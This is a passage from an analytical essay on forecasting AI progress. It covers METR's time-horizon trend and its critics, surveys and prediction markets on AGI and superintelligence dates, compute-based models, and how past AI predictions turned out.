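| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years after its publication, the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. Yet the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s and was falling for most of that time. The formula fit the total population well until the 1990s, but a forecaster who watched birth rates would have known much earlier that it was going to fail. Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and argues that projecting the current growth rate forward is not enough to show that rapid growth will last.

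How far the AI trends can be extended depends on what drives the improvement. One driver is spending, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Some of the improvement may also come from the later stage of training, which relies on automatic checks. Companies could expand this stage very quickly when it used only a small share of their computing, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing.

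None of this shows when the curve will bend. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing and data and found no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the work. Even if the curve is certain to flatten, it may do so well above the human level. The population example gives good reason to distrust extrapolations over decades, but less reason to distrust METR's trend over the next year.

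### Tests that run out

An agent's horizon can't be measured unless it fails some of the tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest, which is why the upper end of its confidence interval was so high. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or due to chance.

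The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, answers that the tests become too easy only because METR asks for 50 per cent success. The same tests can still measure progress if the requirement is 80 per cent, and more so at 95. He is right, and the success rate also matters in practice. An unsupervised agent that gets each stage of a ten-stage project right half the time finishes about one project in a thousand, compared with about one in nine if it gets each stage right 80 per cent of the time.

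Timing people on a three-month task is expensive because researchers have to pay several of them for three months each, so METR relies partly on estimates of how long its longest tasks would take people. The human times are therefore least certain at the top of the curve, where forecasters begin their extrapolations.

### Tasks that a program can mark

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. Much of his case rests on differences that METR had already listed between its original tasks and real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, which restricts the form of the answers and leaves little room for judgement. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to conserve scarce resources, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Witkin also objects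 that the scale is based on the times of a small, unrepresentative group of people.

Benchmarks that are marked automatically are biased towards the kind of work that training improves most, because developers also use automatic checks to train their models. Similarly, a school that taught only multiple-choice questions would see its pupils' multiple-choice scores rise faster than their essays improved. The scores would be genuine, but anyone who used them to predict the quality of the essays would overestimate it.

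"Almost nothing" is too strong, though, because companies pay a great deal for software that passes its tests, and the proofs of 2026 came from the same kind of training. The differences METR listed are a reason to expect a gap between its tasks and real work, but they do not show how wide the gap is or whether it is growing.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) bears on the size of the gap because it estimates how often the company's agents finish without human help the tasks its researchers give them.

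| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rise has at least two possible causes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the models may have improved or the researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate. A change in the mix could also hide progress if people gave better agents harder work.

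Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. Agents did better at communication than at writing code for running models, even though a program can test such code more easily than it can judge a memo, so the figures do not fit a simple division between checkable work, where AI excels, and everything else. Such code may be harder because it has to fit into a large system that other people built, or researchers may be easier to satisfy with a memo.

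Another METR experiment points to the same conclusion. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR entered six models in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement now takes people about $2,500 of labour. With up to $10,000 a run, the best two models achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and two older ones achieved none that held up when checked. The models gained this little even though the contest is scored automatically by time, so automatic scoring alone does not make a task easy for AI. Volunteers had already made the easy improvements, and the agents had to find ones that skilled people had missed. Companies have since released stronger models.

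### Naam's case against the charts

Naam uses the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the charts are badly misleading. For tasks that the companies' own staff delegate, he calculates a horizon at 80 per cent success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. By his calculations, the horizon in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

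Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, or two years at METR's current rate. His argument therefore depends more on his other claim, that the gap is widening. He says that between June and October OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied.

Much of the gap in levels may come from differences in whose working time is measured. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are those of researchers who know their own code, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, which METR's trend would cover in about six months. The longer horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolated rather than measured, because he applies the rule of five index points per doubling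 to models more capable than those it was based on.

His choice of 80 per cent affects the growth rate even more. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, then fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's success rates gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. These curves are crude because each is based on only two points, and most of the values lie outside the range that the points cover. Still, the same figures can support both a fast trend and a nearly flat one. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

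A METR researcher's essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, gives examples that the office figures leave out. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, and have converted a very large game to run on another system, jobs that would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. These projects had unusually clear specifications, so they do not refute Naam, but they show that real software work includes months-long projects that agents can largely finish as well as quarter-hour chores that they get wrong.

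Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an employer can delegate without supervision. But he has not shown that progress on real work is slow. OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. We would need a longer series of results, with a stable mix of tasks, to tell whether performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks or at the same pace with a lag.

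### Where superintelligence would be on the curve

Even if METR's trend continued for years and held for real work, a forecaster would still have to choose the time horizon that counts as human-level AI. One forecaster might choose a month of work, about 167 hours, and another a decade, about 20,000 hours. These horizons are 6.9 doublings apart, so forecasters who agree about the whole curve can still differ on the date of human-level AI by two years at the current doubling rate, or by four years at the older one.

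Superintelligence is harder to place on the scale than human-level AI, because the scale measures tasks by how long they take people and has no value for a task that no person can do. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years without a proof, so how long it takes people to prove is still unknown. A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would stand out by doing work for which there are no human times. As Marcus points out, the horizon also mainly concerns software, which is too narrow for Bostrom's definition.

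The Epoch index doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, but it has a similar gap. GPT-5 scores 150 because Epoch chose that number, and no score represents the best human in every field. Once a model reaches 100 per cent on all the benchmarks, the index cannot distinguish it from a better one until somebody writes harder tests, which people must also be able to grade. Moravec at least had a definite threshold, the estimated computing power of a brain. The newer curves measure ability much more directly, but nobody knows where on them to put a threshold.

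## When forecasters expect it and why their dates differ

Forecasters publish dates even though nobody has settled where human-level AI or superintelligence would lie on any curve. Some survey AI researchers and report the median answer. Others combine the predictions of people who forecast regularly and track their accuracy. A third group builds models that start from something measurable, such as computing power, and calculate when AI will reach a chosen level.

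### Surveys of researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to predict when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined this as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Those invited had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence, belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers, or were among the 100 most cited living authors in the field. The 170 who replied had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance that such a machine would exist, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

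Müller and Bostrom asked separately how likely it was that, once high-level machine intelligence existed, superintelligence would follow, with machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Most respondents therefore doubted the strong form of the speed claim, but thought superintelligence would probably follow within a generation. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90 per cent among respondents from the conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50 per cent among the most cited authors.

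These answers imply a much later date for superintelligence than for human-level AI. Someone who gave all the median answers would reach even odds of superintelligence only in the late 2060s, nearly thirty years after her date for high-level machine intelligence. This estimate uses linear interpolation between her answers and assumes that the time from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence does not depend on when the former arrives. The late 2060s date is also only for superiority in most professions, which is less than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

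A much larger survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, showed how strongly the wording of a question affects the answers. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked some of the 2,778 researchers who took part when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

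Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. For any year *t*, consistent answers should therefore satisfy

P(all tasks by *t*) ≤ P(all occupations by *t*)

The researchers' combined answers broke this rule by 69 years. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts told both groups to consider only what would be feasible. The questions about occupations also asked people to estimate when particular jobs could be automated and to name one that would be among the last. This may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases, though nobody has shown that it caused the gap.

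AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so a difference between the people in the two groups is an unlikely explanation. Comparing an earlier poll with Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests a similar effect, but this evidence is weaker because the respondents were different people. In the earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference, 41 per cent of respondents said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent said that the chance of machines doing most professions would never reach 50 per cent.

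The answers also changed quickly. When AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to 738 researchers in 2022, the 50 per cent dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. In about a year, those dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, so a large revision was reasonable. Still, people who give such different dates for all tasks and all occupations, which are nearly the same event, probably do not have a settled date in mind before somebody asks.

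### Panels, platforms and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Panel members predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute counted AI as AGI only if it was better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

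The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent).

On the website Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and revise it, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On July 26, 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a conversation test, a test of language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as the first general AI system, it must pass harder tests, including one in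 which it assembles a detailed model car. A forecaster who expects robots to improve slowly could therefore predict very different dates for the two without being pessimistic about machine reasoning.

Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money instead of scores. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30 per cent. This works less well for distant events, because traders have to tie up their money for years. Few would bet on superintelligence arriving, since its arrival might make their winnings worthless.

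The writer Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a few popular questions, and that the exact rules for settling a question can defeat its purpose. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, so they could supply forecasts on many more topics. Alexander thinks nobody yet knows how well they will do on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because a forecast of what will happen if no government slows AI down cannot be marked right or wrong if a government does.

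### Models built from inputs

A simple model compares the computation that training a human-level AI would take with the computation that developers can afford. The model's date is the first year *t* in which

S(*t*) · H(*t*) · E(*t*) ≥ R

S is the money spent on the largest training run, H is the number of operations that a dollar buys, and E is the efficiency of AI software compared with a base year. Forecasters call the product of these three "effective compute". R is the number of operations that training would take with the base year's software.

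Forecasters can estimate the left side from past trends, but R is much harder because nobody has trained such a system. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, two people whose values of R differed by a factor of a million would get dates six years apart. With slower growth, the gap would be wider. In a well-known 2020 model of this type, Cotra based her values of R on biology. The lowest came from the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and the highest from all the computation that evolution might have needed. She estimated a 50% chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

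The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, uses a more elaborate model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which AI can also speed up its own development. The model gives dates for a series of milestones. One of the earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions to produce a range of dates with probabilities.

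The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays an article in The Guardian, gave the resulting date for superintelligence as 2034. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

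The largest change came on November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

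Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which gave the earliest dates, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4 per cent. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and half of those reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures.

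Such an unlikely observation is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. Lifland and colleagues considered several ways the model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement is also uncertain, since METR's own range went as low as 1.3 and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind it. The median of February 2027 rests on a handful of extreme simulations, so it deserves less confidence than such a precise date might suggest.

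They also tried simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker support than it appears, because all the extrapolations extend a short period of fast progress and most rely on information from the same company.

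These models do not remove personal judgement either. A colleague of Kokotajlo's got later dates than he did from the same model, and AI Futures Project attributed much of the gap to a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt progress in coding agents would lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while his colleague felt it would take longer.

### The dates side by side

Where this table lists only a year, the source gives a 50 per cent chance by that year, subject to the condition in the last column.

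| Source and time of forecast | Date | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2116 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science |
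| HotNews.ro on the AI Futures Project, January 2026 | 2034 | Superintelligence | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI | None |
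| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | "First general AI system" | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Only the 2034 forecast is explicitly for superintelligence, and the people who made it have since changed their minds about the earlier steps. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be far better. Some of the other forecasts are for machines that outperform human workers across a wide range of jobs, but none requires a machine to far exceed the best human minds in almost every field. Anyone who uses these forecasts to predict when superintelligence will arrive therefore has to estimate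 how long it would take to follow.

### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in dates comes from forecasters using one word for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz points out that "timelines" can mean the time until AI has a particular ability, until it takes over AI research, until people can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead. An AI might replace the researchers at an AI company in 2027 and still be worse than a good barrister or diplomat in 2040. Someone could therefore accept both Lifland's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher and the institute's date for AGI.

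But some of the disagreement is real. Building AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as building the institute's AGI. Lifland and colleagues gave the former a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the median answers from the institute's experts imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts answered six months before METR's assessment, which may explain part of the gap, but the assessment would have had to change their views enormously to explain all of it.

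Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people with the most alarming short-term forecasts as a small world whose premises are still hotly contested. Cotra, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who thinks there is a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. People who know each other well and read the same evidence may repeat one another's mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

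Company leaders have also given early dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He sees unreleased models before outsiders do, but his company also benefits when investors expect fast progress. Neither fact settles whether he is right. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

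A survey's results depend on who replies, even when everyone in a field is invited. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65 per cent of the people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence replied, compared with 10 per cent of the Greek researchers. The conference group was therefore overrepresented in the combined result, and its median date of 2040 was eight to ten years earlier than the other three groups' medians.

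The conditions a forecast assumes can change it as much as the forecaster's beliefs about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. If she also thinks there is a one-third chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her overall probability is 40 per cent. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, so their forecast describes a future they hope to prevent. Mowshowitz also expects a pause to delay these events, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

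People who agree on when AI will automate AI research can still differ by decades on superintelligence if they disagree about how much AI progress will speed up further progress. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of chips. His simple model, which Lifland and colleagues cite, gives superintelligence in about a year if this feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration. If it is weaker, getting from automated AI research to superintelligence could take as long as Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected.

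A model's starting point can also be wrong. If Naam is right that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in real work, forecasters who start from the chart may predict the automation of research, and everything that depends on it, too early.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the disagreement to underlying beliefs about how technology develops over long periods. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, the mid-2040s, depends on his belief that a new technology will take over whenever an old one levels off. A sceptic who expects today's methods to level off, and sees no reason why a successor should arrive on time, can look at the same curves and give no date. Evidence also affects the dates. Lifland moved his median by about three years in response to METR's assessment, probably without changing his beliefs about long-run technological development.

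### What a median year hides

The median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Someone who gave those answers thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive in the 53 years between 2022 and 2075, with 18 of those years before the median date and 35 after it. Quoting only the median leaves out this range. A person who was almost certain that it would arrive between 2038 and 2042 could have the same median, but would have much less reason to prepare for an early arrival or a long wait.

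The median also does not show how widely respondents disagreed. For the 50 per cent mark, the median was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some people gave very late years and the form allowed any year up to 5000. Müller and Bostrom excluded anyone who ticked "never" from these figures. This made little difference at the 50 per cent mark, where only seven people ticked it, but 28 of the 170 ticked it at the 90 per cent mark. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median for the 90 per cent mark falls at about the 60th percentile of the years given, so it would probably be later than the reported 2075.

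The year a forecaster considers most likely can also differ from her median. If she gives a 10 per cent chance to the years before 2027, 25 per cent to 2027, 20 per cent to 2028 and 45 per cent to everything later, her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, when Kokotajlo's group published AI 2027, the title named the year he considered most likely, although he thought the event would more likely come later.

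## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

People have made predictions about AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check many of them, though not forecasts for 2030 or 2050. Both optimists and sceptics have been badly wrong. Early optimists expected machines to match people by the 1980s, while some sceptics said language models could never do things that the models were doing within about a year.

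### The early optimists

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that scientists could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves, and they thought that ten carefully chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" toward at least one of these goals in a summer.

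In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth, predicting a significant advance on at least one problem in AI. Later writers often exaggerate this into a promise to solve AI in two months. The original prediction arguably came true, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the workshop with a program that proved theorems in logic. But McCarthy's group badly underestimated how hard the problems were, since computers could not use language well for another sixty years or more.

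Simon's forecasts are easier to check. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 computers ran payrolls and gave engineers advice on narrow subjects, but no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Simon had based his forecasts on programs that solved small puzzles by searching through possible moves. When researchers tried the same methods on larger problems, the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially.

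### The sceptics

Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's chess forecast in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, noting that no program could yet play even amateur chess and that Simon's deadline was only two years away. In 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus protested that he had described only the programs of the day. The report's wording supports him, and he was right to doubt Simon's deadline.

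Dreyfus argued that strong chess players notice the promising part of the board without checking the alternatives one by one, and that programs that relied only on such checking would not get far. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was probably right about how people play chess, but a machine could win without playing that way.

Critics of language models have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no model trained on text alone, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested that language models might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to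 talk to people. Readers soon reported that chatbots explained the sentence correctly.

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he says that a responsible sceptic should avoid claims like Chomsky's and predictions that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". That phrase comes from an article Gary Marcus published eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Marcus was wrong if he meant that progress would stop, but he correctly predicted that language models would keep inventing facts, which they still sometimes do.

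Dreyfus's predictions were more accurate when he doubted a deadline than when he doubted a method. A prediction that a machine will not do something by 1967 covers only ten years of research. But if the prediction is that a kind of machine will never do it, a single success by any later version refutes it.

### A study of 95 predictions

Judging how well forecasters do in general requires a systematic collection of predictions, rather than individual hits and misses. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

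Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction and used the median answer. Some predictions were about superintelligence or partly intelligent machines, and he did not adjust their dates.

The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that both groups' predictions looked much like the 15 that had already failed. They also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only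 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and lay predictions about AI was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how the forecaster reached the prediction, where "expert authority" seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

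Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

On these figures, people who work on general intelligence expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. This gap does not show which group is right, because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

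The preference for dates about twenty years ahead remained after the correction, at least outside the "others" group. One explanation is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important without letting anyone prove her wrong during her career. Another is that people say twenty years when they have no idea. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence, and it is an even weaker reason to dismiss recent forecasts. A 2010 forecast that AI was twenty years away, for example, was for 2030, which has not come yet.

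Even without the record of past predictions, there is reason to expect experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI. People develop good judgement when they make similar decisions often and soon learn the results. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but somebody who predicts human-level AI may never find out whether the prediction was right.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts over a few years avoid part of this problem because people can check them against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

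| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Even people who worried about fast progress had not expected this. In an exchange in late 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more.

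The experts considered the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to one. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the true figure is probably much closer to four to one.

The same superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured, and the experts expected 60 times as much, so underestimating AI was not part of a general caution about technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*,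 had also found that models predict better than expert judgement. However, many of the 38 questions concerned things that change slowly, which are easy to predict by extending a trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better a few years later, when they had more data and a shorter period to predict. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later. Most of them had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

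| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

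The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, and the others included both overestimates and underestimates. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. Correcting that figure would have removed only a small part of the error, since many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple and it rose almost fivefold.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

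In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He reasoned about what engineers could do next with the language models of the time, and expected chatbots first, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that check one another's work. Developers built all of these, in roughly that order.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 of the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 and marks 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. Claims about the technology did better than claims about society. The share marked right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The totals are only a rough guide, because the marking took about an hour and was largely intuitive, and some of the claims were as vague as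 "the hype is building".

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Clara Collier (2026) interviews Kokotajlo about his errors. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, and he concedes that this mostly did not happen. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they used problems in programming, mathematics and web research. Some events happened earlier than he predicted. Astral Codex Ten points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when he had said 2024, and that AI beat people at *Diplomacy* about three years before he expected.

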